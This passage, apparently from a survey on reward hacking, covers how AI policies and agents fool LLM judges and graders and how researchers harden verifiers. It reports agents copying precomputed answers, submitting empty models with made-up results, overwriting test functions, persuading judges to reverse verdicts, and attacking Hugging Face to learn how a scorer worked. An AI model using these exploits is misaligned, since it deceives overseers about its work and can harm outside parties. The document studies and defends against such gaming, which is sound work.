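Another option is to extract the final answer from the response and show the judge only that. This removes confident openings, fake system notices and persuasive explanations. However, the extraction program makes mistakes. The choice of extraction method can change a model's score on a mathematics benchmark by up to 10 points. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, and the most common reasons for rejecting these were differences in language, formatting or notation.

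Extraction also hides evidence that the judge may need. In the experiment by Moya and colleagues, the verifier saw only the last two digits of each sequence, and the policy learned to get only those right. Extraction works best when a short answer contains everything that matters, so it can't be used to judge whether an essay's conclusion follows from its evidence.

Showing the judge the policy's reasoning can reveal a lucky guess, but it also gives the policy more text it can use to influence the verdict. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained on a process reward model's scores. When researchers rephrased the policy's responses, 43% of its gain in reward disappeared, so much of the gain had come from how the policy worded its reasoning. In another run, a policy trained with a process reward model fell from 71.11% to 31.16% accuracy on school mathematics problems.

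### When the author and the judge share a conversation

The judge may also see earlier drafts and its own comments on them. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, studied this with 23 college application essays. One copy of a model, the judge, scored each essay and suggested improvements, and another copy, the author, rewrote it. The two copies repeated this five times. Human graders with a background in the humanities then scored every version using the same rubric, without seeing the conversation.

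When GPT-3.5 was both policy and judge, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. This happened without any change to the model's weights. The judge and the human graders agreed that grammar and punctuation kept improving, but the human scores for depth, detail and style levelled off after the first rewrite or declined towards the end.

Pan and colleagues then varied whether the author and the judge each saw one or three previous rounds, testing all four combinations. When both saw the same number, the judge's scores clearly diverged from the human ones, and sharing three rounds was worse than sharing one. When the numbers differed, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The amount of information can't explain this, because the pair did worse when both copies saw one round than when one of them saw three.

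A separate copy of GPT-3.5 scored each essay without seeing the conversation, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. Because the model and rubric were the same, the shared conversation seems to have inflated the original judge's scores. Pan and colleagues suggest that sharing context leads the writer and the judge to misread the rubric in the same way. The experiment was small, so the differences between the four combinations may be less clear than they appear. GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and the human scores for its later drafts improved.

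Later results show that giving the judge a fresh context is not enough to prevent gaming when a policy is trained against it. Lyu and colleagues had judges score responses without any history of earlier attempts, and the policy still found patterns that fooled them. A policy's weights can retain what earned a reward in earlier attempts.

### Arguing with the judge after its verdict

Some systems let a judge reconsider, which gives the policy or its user a chance to argue. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between two answers to each of 100 prompts. They then challenged the verdict by expressing doubt, claiming that experts disagreed, or giving reasons to prefer a particular answer.

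The judges rarely changed their verdicts when they received the same prompt again or a neutral request to reconsider, but they reversed 49% of their verdicts when the challenge favoured the answer they had rejected. Dutta and Moharir classified 64% of these reversals as harmful. Claims of expert disagreement were especially effective at causing reversals. The judges reported high confidence even in verdicts they easily abandoned.

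A second test suggests that the challenges mainly made the judges' verdicts less stable, rather than moving them toward the answer the challenge supported. Dutta and Moharir chose which answer to support without regard to the first verdict, so a challenge could also defend that verdict. The judges changed 19.4% of their verdicts, but they were 1.8 percentage points less likely to choose the supported answer than after a neutral request.

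The two results are hard to reconcile if judges just follow the argument. If half the challenges opposed the first verdict and overturned it 49% of the time, while the other half left it unchanged, judges would be about 25 points more likely to choose the supported answer. The 49% figure therefore probably overstates how precisely someone could steer a judge.

If a policy could appeal only after losing, every reversal would be in its favour, so appeals would help it even if the judge were equally likely to reverse a verdict in either direction. A system could prevent this by ending the conversation after the verdict, or by sending any appeal to a new judge that sees both answers but not the policy's argument.

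### Keeping the policy away from the grader

Changing what the judge sees does not help if the policy can alter the score directly. This risk grows when the policy is an agent that can run programs and edit files. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 models from 2024 and 2025 took such shortcuts in tasks like analysing logs and speeding up programs. The graders were ordinary programs, but a policy that could edit a learned judge's prompt or recorded scores could take the same shortcuts.

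In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain entries in a large log. It found a file of precomputed answers and copied them. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a model. It read the program that checked submissions, noticed that it never loaded the model, and submitted an empty file in place of the model, along with made-up results.

Thaman then made the environment harder to exploit by restricting which files the agents could read, protecting the files involved in grading, requiring a strict output format, verifying individual steps and randomising intermediate results. The share of runs with an exploit fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. Task success went from 83.2% to 82.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

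Stricter protection of the grading process reduced exploits by 41.5% on its own, and restricting file access reduced them by 36.9%. If these effects were independent, the two measures together would prevent about 63% of exploits. The full set of measures prevented 87.7%, so they probably blocked different exploits.

These rates apply to existing models that received no further training in the environment. A policy trained in it might find exploits that the tested models did not. Thaman's detection rules could also miss new kinds of exploits, and Thaman expects the benefit of such measures to shrink unless developers keep updating them.

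Harder tasks also led to more exploits, even though the available shortcuts stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 exploited none of the standard tasks but 1.8% of the harder ones, and o3's rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. Claude's increase could be due to chance, but the rate rose for all 13 models. Honest solutions typically took 12 tool calls on the standard tasks and 23 on the harder ones, so cheating saved more work on the harder tasks.

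A judge that read the agents' reasoning would have had evidence of many exploits. The models that showed their reasoning explicitly justified 72% of their exploits, often as a sensible way to save time. A judge would have had to detect the other 28% from the agents' actions.

#### Hidden tests and separate permissions

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) describes in more detail how to separate an agent from its grader. In its benchmark, agents build software in 5 to 15 steps. They can often run some public tests as they work, but the final grade depends largely on hidden ones. The grader runs in a separate container (an isolated software environment) with a copy of the agent's work. The agent's code runs there without permission to read the expected outputs or change the score.

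Zeng and colleagues attacked early versions of their own graders to find weaknesses. The table gives three examples.

| Attack | Result | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| A background program changes the recorded score | The step passed | The agent's code cannot write to the score |
| A program reads the expected outputs | 62 of 133 tests passed | Only the grader can read those outputs |
| A program stores its answers to repeated inputs | It appeared 194 times faster, compared with 38 for an honest solution | The inputs change on every timed run |

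These attacks were possible, but they don't show how often an agent would have tried them. Separate permissions stop the first two whatever the agent writes, because the operating system enforces the permissions and no judge has to recognise the attack.

Hidden tests also catch honest mistakes. In one task, a program written by Claude Fable 5.1 passed every public test of web page layout but gave some elements the wrong size. Two of the public tests covered that kind of element, compared with 22 of the hidden tests.

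A policy can learn about a hidden grader through rewards, even if it can't read the grader directly. In most of the earlier experiments, the policies never saw the judge's prompt but still learned what the judge would accept. A policy trained repeatedly against the same hidden tests could similarly learn their quirks. Zeng and colleagues reduce this risk in their optimisation tasks by generating new inputs each time they grade a program.

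Hidden grading may also encourage agents to look for shortcuts. In Thaman's benchmark, exploit rates rose sharply when a task reached its fifth step, the first that the grader checked against data the agent could not see. Thaman suggests that agents take shortcuts more often when they can't check their own work. The longer tasks also involved more work, so hidden grading may not be the only cause.

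Trying to understand a hidden scorer can lead agents to much more serious behaviour. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they seemed to be mainly trying to find out how their scorer worked. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that their goal was to get an automated evaluation system to accept cheated answers to cybersecurity problems, some of them unsolvable.

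#### Separating the example from the reward

When the same model creates a task and writes the program that grades it, the grader can also be too strict or too lenient. Suppose the task is to put the March invoices in a new folder. If the model has prepared a finished example with a folder called "March-2026", it might write a grader that requires that exact name, although the task doesn't, and so rejects correct work. A grader that checked only whether the folder existed would accept an empty one.

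Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) address this in *CUA-GYM* with an "information barrier". They use a four-step process to generate training tasks for agents that operate ordinary software by looking at the screen.

1. One agent reads the task and writes programs that create the starting state and a correctly finished example.
2. A second agent writes the reward program. It can see the task and both states, but not the first agent's programs.
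3. A third agent runs the reward program and sends the work back for revision until the program distinguishes the finished example from the starting state.
4. Several language models vote on whether the task is clear and hard to game, and another model attempts it to check that it is solvable and that the reward matches success.

The barrier separates the agent that writes the example from the agent that writes the reward, not the policy from the grader. It is also incomplete, because the second agent can inspect the finished example and could copy the folder's name from it. The attempts in the last step provide some protection, since they may produce correct solutions that look different from the example.

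Wang and colleagues used this process to create 32,112 tasks. Training on about a third of them raised a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model's success rate from 54.5% to 62.1% on OSWorld-Verified, a separate test of computer use. A larger Qwen model improved from 62.2% to 72.6%. The models therefore learned skills from these rewards that carried over to other tasks, but the gains come from the whole process, so they don't show how much the barrier contributed.

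## Patching a verifier after each exploit

Developers often patch a verifier only after something has exploited it, then wait for the next exploit. AlpacaEval, an automatic leaderboard for chat models, is an early example. For each of 805 instructions, its judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compares a model's answer with a fixed reference answer. The model's score is the percentage of comparisons it wins.

The judge favoured long answers. Dubois and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked one model to answer concisely and then in detail, and its win rate rose from 22.9% to 64.3%. Their patch left the judge alone and corrected its verdicts afterwards. They fitted a formula to the verdicts:

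chance of winning = σ( difference in quality + effect of length + effect of the instruction's difficulty )

Here σ is the same squeezing function as in the reward model's loss. The corrected score sets the effect of length to zero. If two models are equally good but one gains 0.6 from writing more, the longer-writing model wins about 65% of the raw comparisons and 50% after the correction.

With this patch, the win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% when the prompt asked for more or less detail. The leaderboard's correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. However, the correction can remove some of the credit an answer deserves when its extra length makes it better.

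Later that year, in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues (2024) beat the corrected leaderboard by submitting the same reply to every instruction. It won 86.5% of the comparisons after the length correction, while GPT-4o had scored 57.5%. The reply didn't answer any of the instructions, but it imitated the layout of the judge's prompt, so the judge misread what it was comparing. Neither the length correction nor rewording the judge's prompt prevented this. However, people designed the reply, and a policy in training might never write anything like it.

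### Retraining a judge on near-empty replies

Zhao and colleagues found the near-empty replies in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* during a training run in which Qwen2.5-72B compared a policy's responses with reference answers. The run collapsed when the policy learned to write only an opening such as "Solution", which the judge kept accepting. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the policy's divergence from the starting model surged.

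They then submitted ten near-empty replies, including single punctuation marks and a blank space, as answers to five sets of questions. The table shows how often a selection of judges accepted them. The last column gives the highest acceptance rate for any one reply on any one question set.

| Judge | Average false positive rate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
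| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on 160,000 graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Same, with 20,000 truncated answers added | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The last row shows the patched judge, Master-RM. To make it, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 questions from the existing training data and had GPT-4o-mini write a solution to each. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, which usually just states a plan, and labelled it as a wrong answer. None of the ten test replies appeared among these examples, so the judge had learned more than a list of forbidden phrases.

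The patch did little harm to ordinary accuracy. On VerifyBench, a public test of judges that have reference answers, the extra examples lowered accuracy from 95.0% to 94.5%, but on the harder version they raised it from 82.5% to 84.4%. Most of the protection came before the patch, when fine-tuning on ordinary graded answers reduced the average false positive rate from 12.6% to 1.1%.

*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) tested both fine-tuned judges on a large collection of new short strings, each submitted in place of a solution. A problem counted as vulnerable if the judge accepted at least one string. Master-RM was vulnerable on 2% to 10% of problems, depending on the question set, and the judge trained without the 20,000 extra examples on 2% to 11%. The patch had stopped the replies it was designed for but added very little protection against the new ones. Neither judge accepted a wrong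 solution when one of the strings was added to the end of it.

### A hardened judge in training

Li and colleagues also used such strings to harden other judges, and tested one of these judges by training policies against it. They fine-tuned Qwen3-30B on 10,000 examples, half correct answers and half wrong answers or misleading strings. Before fine-tuning, at least one string from a separate collection fooled the judge on 98.3% of problems. Fine-tuning reduced this to 0.4%, and the judge still accepted 99.9% of correct answers.

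They then used each judge to train a half-billion-parameter policy ten times on MATH, a set of competition problems, and ten times on the easier GSM8K. Each run produced 8,000 outputs.

| Result | Original judge | Hardened judge |
|---|---|---|
| MATH: average false positives per run | 655 | 42 |
| MATH: median false positives per run | 168 | 40 |
| MATH: runs with at least 200 false positives | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
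| MATH: share of accepted outputs that were right | 52.5% | 87.9% |
| GSM8K: average false positives per run | 665 | 27 |
| GSM8K: median false positives per run | 86 | 17 |
| GSM8K: runs with at least 200 false positives | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

A few very bad runs, including one GSM8K run with 5,629 false positives, inflate the original judge's averages. The medians still fell by 76% and 80%.

A patch can work against exploits beyond the examples used to make it, as the hardened judge also resisted one that the collection of strings did not cover. Completely empty replies made up 88% of the original judge's false positives. The hardened judge accepted 74 such replies across the two sets of problems, down from 11,594.

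Hardening did not remove every weakness. A fresh search produced 3,954 strings that were not in the first collection, and on 10.25% of problems at least one of them fooled the hardened Qwen3-30B. Across four hardened judges, this rate ranged from 8.75% to 31%. The measure favors the attacker, since a policy would have to find the one string in thousands that works on a given problem. A search aimed specifically at the hardened Qwen3-30B tried 807 candidates and found none that worked. The small policy also found little in 500 training steps, but a larger policy or a longer run might find more.

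Omni-Judge, the judge with the 31% rate, had been trained mostly on strings from two kinds of trick. This hardening barely changed its false positive rate on the separate collection, which was 30% before and 32% after. When Li and colleagues gave nine kinds of trick equal weight, the rate fell to 10% on that collection and to 12.25% on the strings from the fresh search.

Adding examples sometimes made this judge worse. Training on ten strings spread across the nine kinds gave a false positive rate of 4%, while training on fifty, most of them from two kinds, gave 99.9%. With five strings, the rate was 1.25%, but the judge rejected 16.5% of correct answers. Each figure comes from a single fine-tuning run, and a different judge showed no such swings. Developers who add each new exploit to a judge's training data should therefore retest the judge on old exploits and correct answers every time.

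### Exact checks around a judge

Another way to make a judge harder to exploit is to give it less to decide. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) introduces a verifier for agents that operate simulated phone apps, such as email and a calendar. Human annotators listed the actions that complete each task. The verifier ignores browsing and checks every action that changes something against this list. Details such as ID numbers must match exactly, and other rules check the order and timing of actions. A language model judges only the flexible parts, such as the wording of a message.

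This combined verifier matched the human label on 98% of 450 attempts, compared with 72% for a language model that judged the whole attempt alone. Nearly half of the attempts accepted by the language model alone were wrong, compared with 1% of those accepted by the combined verifier.

An agent in training still exploited the part of the verifier that depended on judgment. It filled its messages with code-like text, which caused the judge to wrongly accept them. Froger and colleagues responded by adding a check on the style of the text. This check has little downside in their setting, because an email about a dinner has no reason to contain code, but a verifier for programming tasks couldn't use the same rule. The 98% figure is also a static accuracy, so it doesn't show how long the patch would keep working.

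### Automating the search for exploits

Waiting for a policy to find each exploit wastes training runs, so researchers have begun to automate both finding exploits and patching them. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* for tasks in which agents write programs or work at a command line. The verifiers are ordinary programs, but the same loop could in principle edit a judge's prompt or training data. Before the loop starts, an honest solver has to complete the task within four attempts.

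1. An attacker model tries to pass the verifier without doing the task. It can read the verifier's code and gets up to three attempts. If they all fail, the loop ends.
2. A fixer model studies the successful attack and edits a copy of the verifier to block it. If the fixer decides that the attempt was honest after all, it changes nothing.
3. The solver attempts the task honestly against the edited verifier. If it passes, the system keeps the edit. If it fails, the system undoes the edit and shows the fixer what went wrong.

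The loop then repeats with the new version. Gemini 3 Flash played both attacker and fixer, while stronger models that could not read the code ran the final tests. The idea is that access to the code makes up for the weaker model's lack of skill.

Verifiers for such tasks often need patching. When Zhong and colleagues asked three frontier models to cheat on 1,968 tasks, at least one model succeeded on 323 (16%). A later paper by an overlapping team reports the same number of successful attacks but gives the share as 409 of 1,860 tasks (22%), so the exact share depends on how they counted.

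#### Faster programs and a manipulated clock

The first case study used KernelBench, where agents write programs for graphics processors. The verifier checks the output and computes

speedup = running time of the reference program / running time of the submitted program

An agent could replace the timing function with one that always returned zero, which made any program look infinitely fast. Slowing the reference program also raises the speedup ratio. One attacker in the loop did this and earned a reported speedup of 93,862. The stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro never found this exploit in 49 attempts without the code.

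All 100 tasks used the same verifier, so the fixers shared their patches. The final version for the first task combined patches from 13 other tasks. The table shows its results against Gemini 3.1 Pro, which either followed descriptions of published exploits or had to invent its own attacks.

| Version | Published exploits that worked | Invented attacks that worked | Honest solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
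| Original | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| Round 5 | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Round 5, relaxed | 41% | 61% | 98% |
| Round 11 | 0% | 0% | 94% |
| Round 13 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Round 13, relaxed | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The verifier stopped every attack by round 13, but it also rejected every honest solution. To save computing time, Zhong and colleagues had replaced the solver with a stored reference solution. That solution never used the standard function for loading custom programs, so it kept passing after the fixer blocked the function for everyone. In round 11 a fixer tested an honest example of its own, noticed the problem and narrowed the block, but the broad version was copied back from other tasks in the next rounds.

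The relaxed versions come from a later repair, in which a fixer saw the rejected honest solutions and loosened two of the defences. In round 13, the verifier then accepted honest solutions again without letting attacks back in, but in round 5 most of the attacks got through again. The round 5 verifier had therefore seemed strong largely because it rejected everything.

The hardening also worked against attacks invented by Claude Opus 4.7, which succeeded 61% of the time beforehand and in none of 49 attempts afterwards. A true success rate of up to about 6% is still plausible with that sample. Zhong and colleagues also generated these attacks only once and scored the same submissions against every version, so the attackers could not adapt to the patches. The weaker attacker inside the loop, which could read the code, was still finding new exploits when the run ended.

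#### When every task has its own verifier

The second case study was harder. It covered 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, a collection of command-line problems with many different verifiers, and used a language model as the solver. The success rate of attacks that Gemini 3.1 Pro invented fell from 39.2% to 16.7%, and that of published exploits fell from 50% to 39%. But the pass rate of honest attempts also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%.

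The gap between the success rates of honest work and cheating grew from about 37 to 48 percentage points for invented attacks. It stayed at about 26 points for published exploits because the patches blocked honest and dishonest attempts equally.

In one task, agents had to repair a faulty logistic regression, a simple statistical model. Some cheated by faking the signal that the calculation had finished, so the fixer added a test that compared the program's gradients with a reference. The test stopped the cheating, but it also rejected honest repairs that added regularisation, which is a standard way to avoid overfitting but changes the gradients.

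Some verifiers are impossible to patch. One task asked the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody could recover the data. Inside the test environment, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion, and the verifier would need access to the underlying disk to detect the difference.

### Protecting honest solutions

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) redesigned the loop to do less damage. They first moved the verifier into a separate environment and copied in only the files the agent was supposed to produce. The fixer could then edit both the verifier and the list of files to copy. Each patch had to pass three checks.

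- A language model reviews the patch and rejects it if it removes an important test or changes the task.
- Every stored honest solution has to pass again.
- A new solver has to complete the task without hints.

The last check catches damage that testing against stored solutions misses. In one task, all 11 stored solutions still passed after a patch, but the patch left out a file that a new honest solution needed. The system rejected the patch, and the fixer restored the file while keeping the added protection.

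GPT-5.6 Luna ran the loop on 102 Terminal Bench tasks. The table shows how the stronger Claude Opus 5 did against each version. The last two rows show variants of the method. In one, the fixer received up to 15 successful attacks at once and made a single repair. The other ran the full loop without the three checks.

| Version | Honest attempts that passed | Attacks without help | Attacks using published exploits | Attacks with access to the verifier's code |
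|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Separate environment | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Round 2 | 92.8% | 18.3% | 10.5% | 76.8% |
| Round 5 | 91.8% | 13.1% | 7.2% | 72.9% |
| Round 10 | 91.5% | 12.7% | 7.2% | 67.0% |
| Round 15 | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |
| Single repair | 93.8% | 24.5% | 15.4% | 83.3% |
| Full loop without checks | 71.2% | 7.5% | 4.9% | 57.5% |

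Honest attempts passed almost as often after 15 rounds as before. Without the checks, the verifier became somewhat harder to attack but rejected far more honest attempts. The gap between honest attempts and attacks with access to the code was 28 points with the checks and 14 without them.

Moving the verifier, an interface change made before any patching, accounted for about 85% of the drop in attacks using published exploits and about 69% of the drop in attacks without help. When Zeng and colleagues ran the patching loop without this change, published exploits still worked 82.0% of the time at the end. Patching helped most against attackers who could read the code, and moving the verifier alone hardly stopped them.

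#### One task, round by round

A task that required the agent to fix a bug in Astropy, a library for astronomers, shows why repeated patching did better than a single repair. The verifier ran in a separate environment but still received the agent's whole working folder, including tests that the agent could rewrite. The fixer changed this so that only the one file that needed fixing was transferred, and added its own tests.

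Those tests used a function from NumPy, a mathematics library, to compare numbers, and the attacker replaced that function with one that did nothing. The fixer wrote a separate comparison function, but the attacker overwrote it. When the fixer put the comparisons directly into the tests, the attacker invented answers for the specific test cases, skipped tests, or ended the program early. The fixer then made the verifier check correctness independently and confirm that every test had run.

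Claude Opus 5, with access to the code, then failed in all three attempts against this version. It succeeded in all three against the version with a single repair, which still relied on the NumPy function. The later exploits targeted the fixer's own patches, so the fixer could not have learned about them from a list of attacks on the original verifier.

#### Transfer to other tasks and attackers

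The method also worked on 53 KernelBench tasks and on 155 tasks from SETA, a collection of automatically generated command-line problems. On KernelBench, the success rate of Claude Opus 5's unaided attacks fell from 93.1% to zero. Attacks with access to the code still succeeded 81.1% of the time, so a rate of zero can depend on what the attacker knows.

On SETA, the success rate of Claude's attacks without help fell from 90.1% to 35.1%. The pass rate for honest attempts also dropped more there, from 95.3% to 90.3% for Claude and from 92.5% to 84.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

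Across the three collections, Claude Opus 5 could initially exploit 295 tasks without help. After the weaker models hardened the verifiers, it failed in all three attempts on 201 of those tasks, or about two thirds, although three attempts is a light test.

### Whether patching converges

Patching is worthwhile partly because the same exploits recur across many tasks, so one repair can protect a whole collection. Some patches also stop exploits that nobody had seen, as the hardened Qwen3-30B judge did with empty replies. Patching can work even if some flaws remain, as long as they are too rare or unreliable for the policy to get enough reward to learn to exploit them. None of the 20 training runs with the hardened judge collapsed into false positives.

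Zhong and colleagues add that an attacker and a policy from the same generation of models will probably find similar exploits. If so, an attacker's failure to find any is good evidence that the policy won't find any either, at least until the next generation arrives.

The gains from patching shrink quickly. In the Terminal Bench experiment, attacks with access to the code fell by about 10 points a round in the first two rounds but by only 0.8 points a round in the last five. At that pace, reaching zero would take about 80 more rounds.

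A verifier with a few common flaws and many rare ones would produce this pattern. Suppose an attacker finds one exploit in 20% of attempts and forty others in 1% of attempts each, independently. About 46% of attempts find at least one exploit. Patching the common exploit reduces this to 33%, but patching ten of the others only reduces it to 26%. In training, the policy can move on to one of the remaining exploits, as it did when Lyu and colleagues blocked the first one it used.

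An automated loop also protects less well against exploits that its attacker doesn't find. On Terminal Bench, the first version of the loop more than halved the success rate of attacks invented by a model, but reduced that of exploits proposed by people by only about a fifth. Some disputes also have no technical answer. For example, whether a repair that adds regularisation counts as solving the task depends on what the task's author wanted, and neither the attacker nor the fixer has that information.

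The evidence that patching converges is limited to attackers with a particular level of skill and access, and it is stronger for ordinary programs than for learned judges. Separating permissions can permanently stop an attack, whereas fine-tuning a judge on one trick can make it more or less vulnerable to others. The two automated loops hardened only programs, and neither team trained a policy against the hardened versions. Researchers study separately whether a verifier can keep up with a policy that is still learning, by updating the verifier during training.

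Deciding when to stop is difficult too. The first loop ends after three failed attacks, but an attacker that succeeds 10% of the time fails three times in a row in 73% of cases. Showing with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1% would take about 300 failures in a row. In one KernelBench test, where the attacker couldn't read the code and the fixers didn't share patches, the verifier met the loop's standard for robustness after two rounds. Claude Opus 4.7 then beat the patched verifier in 61% of attempts, the same rate as against the original.

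## Retraining the verifier alongside the policy

A fixed verifier can become less accurate during training because the policy's outputs change. This is called verifier drift. Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of ordinary wrong answers and 90% of wrong answers that contain a certain trick. If the trick appears in 2% of the policy's wrong answers, the verifier accepts about 12% of all wrong answers. If training raises the trick's share to half, the verifier accepts 50%.

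The share of the policy's wrong answers that Wang's three fixed judges accepted roughly tripled during training. Gupta and Joshi also cite a process reward model that lost accuracy as reinforcement learning went on. They caution that almost all published error rates come from fixed sets of outputs, and treat drift as only a hypothesis for verifiers that have reference answers.

Updating the verifier during training could counter drift, but the update needs information about which new outputs are good. People can supply it, or developers can try to get it from other models.

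### New preference labels each round

The most direct method is to collect new preferences on the policy's latest outputs and retrain the reward model on them. Companies that use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) often repeat the whole process several times, which is called iterated RLHF. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested how well this works. As in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a larger "gold" reward model, here with 7 billion parameters, stood in for people. Each round had four steps.

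1. The latest policy, a model with 410 million parameters, writes two responses to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. The gold model marks the better response in each pair.
3. A new reward model with 70 million parameters trains on these preferences.
4. The policy trains against the new reward model for 6,000 steps.

With one round, the gold score became negative once the policy's KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200. After four rounds that each restarted from the original policy, the gold score stayed positive even at high divergence.

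Training each reward model on the preferences from all rounds so far gave the best results. By the fourth round, the reward model has four times as much data, which reduces overoptimisation by itself. However, the gold score also improved greatly when each reward model used only the newest 1,000 pairs, the same amount as in the first round. Labels on the policy's current outputs therefore help even when the amount of data stays the same.

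Averaging the scores or weights of reward models from different rounds worked no better than using the latest model. With larger reward models of 160 million parameters, taking the average or lowest score came close to the results of pooling all the preferences.

#### Restarting the policy

A better reward model may not repair a policy that has already learned to game an earlier one. Wolf and colleagues compared restarting each round from the original policy with continuing from the latest one. Restarting was the most reliable choice. When training continued from the latest policy, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Long optimisation had made that policy's outputs less varied, so the policy had fewer alternatives to learn from.

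A compromise was to start each round from a blend of the latest policy's weights and the weights used to start the previous round. Results improved steadily on average, but this method couldn't fix the runs with the worst gaming. Restarting also has a drawback, because it discards whatever the policy learned in earlier rounds.

#### Whether the rounds converge

The improvements became small after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. In theory, the process could settle on a stable reward model, one that stays the same when developers optimise a policy against it and retrain it on that policy's outputs. A theorem guarantees this under certain conditions, including that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's outputs. Wolf and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning generally breaks this condition, since a slightly different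 reward can lead to a very different policy.

The models were tiny by current standards, and the gold model gave consistent labels at no cost. Without a gold model, people would have to label every new batch, and the policy's outputs can also fool them.

### Training on outputs that fool the reward model

Ordinary outputs may not reveal a reward model's worst errors until the policy has begun to exploit them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, therefore trained a separate policy, the attacker, to find those errors first. Their method, Adv-RM, uses two reward models. The attacker earns

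R₁ − λR₂, if R₁ is above a threshold

where R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, R₂ is the score from the other one, and λ is between 8 and 12. The threshold is the average R₁ that the starting policy earns on the same prompt. Responses below it receive a heavy penalty.

The formula favours responses that the two reward models disagree about. With λ = 10, a response with scores of 1.5 and −0.5 gets 6.5, while one with scores of 1.5 and 1.0, which is probably good, gets −8.5.

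Bukharin and colleagues then keep the attacks that score well on R₁ and cause unusually large disagreement. They pair each with an above-average response from the starting policy, label the attack as worse, and add about 1,000 such pairs to the original human preferences. They train a new reward model on the enlarged dataset and repeat the attack. After two rounds, the attacks no longer worked.

The attacker also found flaws in three leading reward models. The table shows how often human annotators judged the attack worse than a response the reward model had scored lower.

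| Reward model | Example of what it overrated | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Repeating the prompt | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Gibberish in the middle of a long text | 83% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Leaving out punctuation | 79% |

Optimising a policy against each reward model for longer than usual produced a successful attack only 18% to 24% of the time. Attacks on one model rarely fooled another, so the flaws were mostly specific to each model.

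#### Gains and costs of adversarial training

When Bukharin and colleagues trained policies on real preference data, those trained with the hardened reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with an ordinary one. The hardened model's static accuracy on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so that score didn't reflect most of the benefit. In a separate test with a gold reward model, the policy's peak quality rose only slightly, and the main gain was that quality didn't fall afterwards.

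The whole process took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Adding more than about 1,000 attacks made the final policy worse, possibly because the attacks were too similar.

Adv-RM needs no new human labels because it assumes that a response is bad if the reward models strongly disagree about it. This assumption held up well for extreme cases. Disagreement had a correlation of −0.70 with the gold score among the attacker's responses, but only −0.05 among ordinary responses. The method can't find a flaw that both reward models share, because their scores would agree. It could also train the new reward model to reject a good response that only the second model scores low.

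These rounds don't involve the policy that developers want to improve, and they end before its training begins. If that policy later finds an exploit the attacker missed, the reward model won't adapt unless developers repeat the process.

### Rewriting rubrics during training

A rubric is easier to update than a reward model's weights, because a language model can add a criterion in one sentence. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a rubric written by people and adds criteria at every training step. For each prompt, the current policy writes eight responses, and a control model, either the original policy or the policy from the previous step, writes eight more. OpenAI's o3-mini compares them in pairs and writes a new weighted criterion for each important difference that the rubric doesn't cover. After removing duplicates,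 the system adds about eight criteria to the rubric and then scores the responses.

For example, one rubric gives an answer 9 points for stating that carbon dioxide turns limewater milky. An answer that adds irrelevant chemistry earns the same 9 points as one that adds a useful fact about the test. Comparing the two answers could produce a criterion that separates them.

Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. If the true reward is a weighted sum of many criteria and the rubric contains only some of them, the error in the policy's update is at most

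G × (total weight of the missing criteria)

where G depends on the policy but not on the rubric. If the missing criteria have a total weight of 6 and the new ones recover 2 of it, this limit falls by a third. The argument assumes that each new criterion belongs to the true reward and has the right weight, which o3-mini can't guarantee.

The table compares policies trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several kinds of rubric. It shows how often each policy's answers won on two benchmarks that use language models as judges.

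| Training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| Same, with fixed general criteria added | 44.4% | 30.3% | 53.8% |
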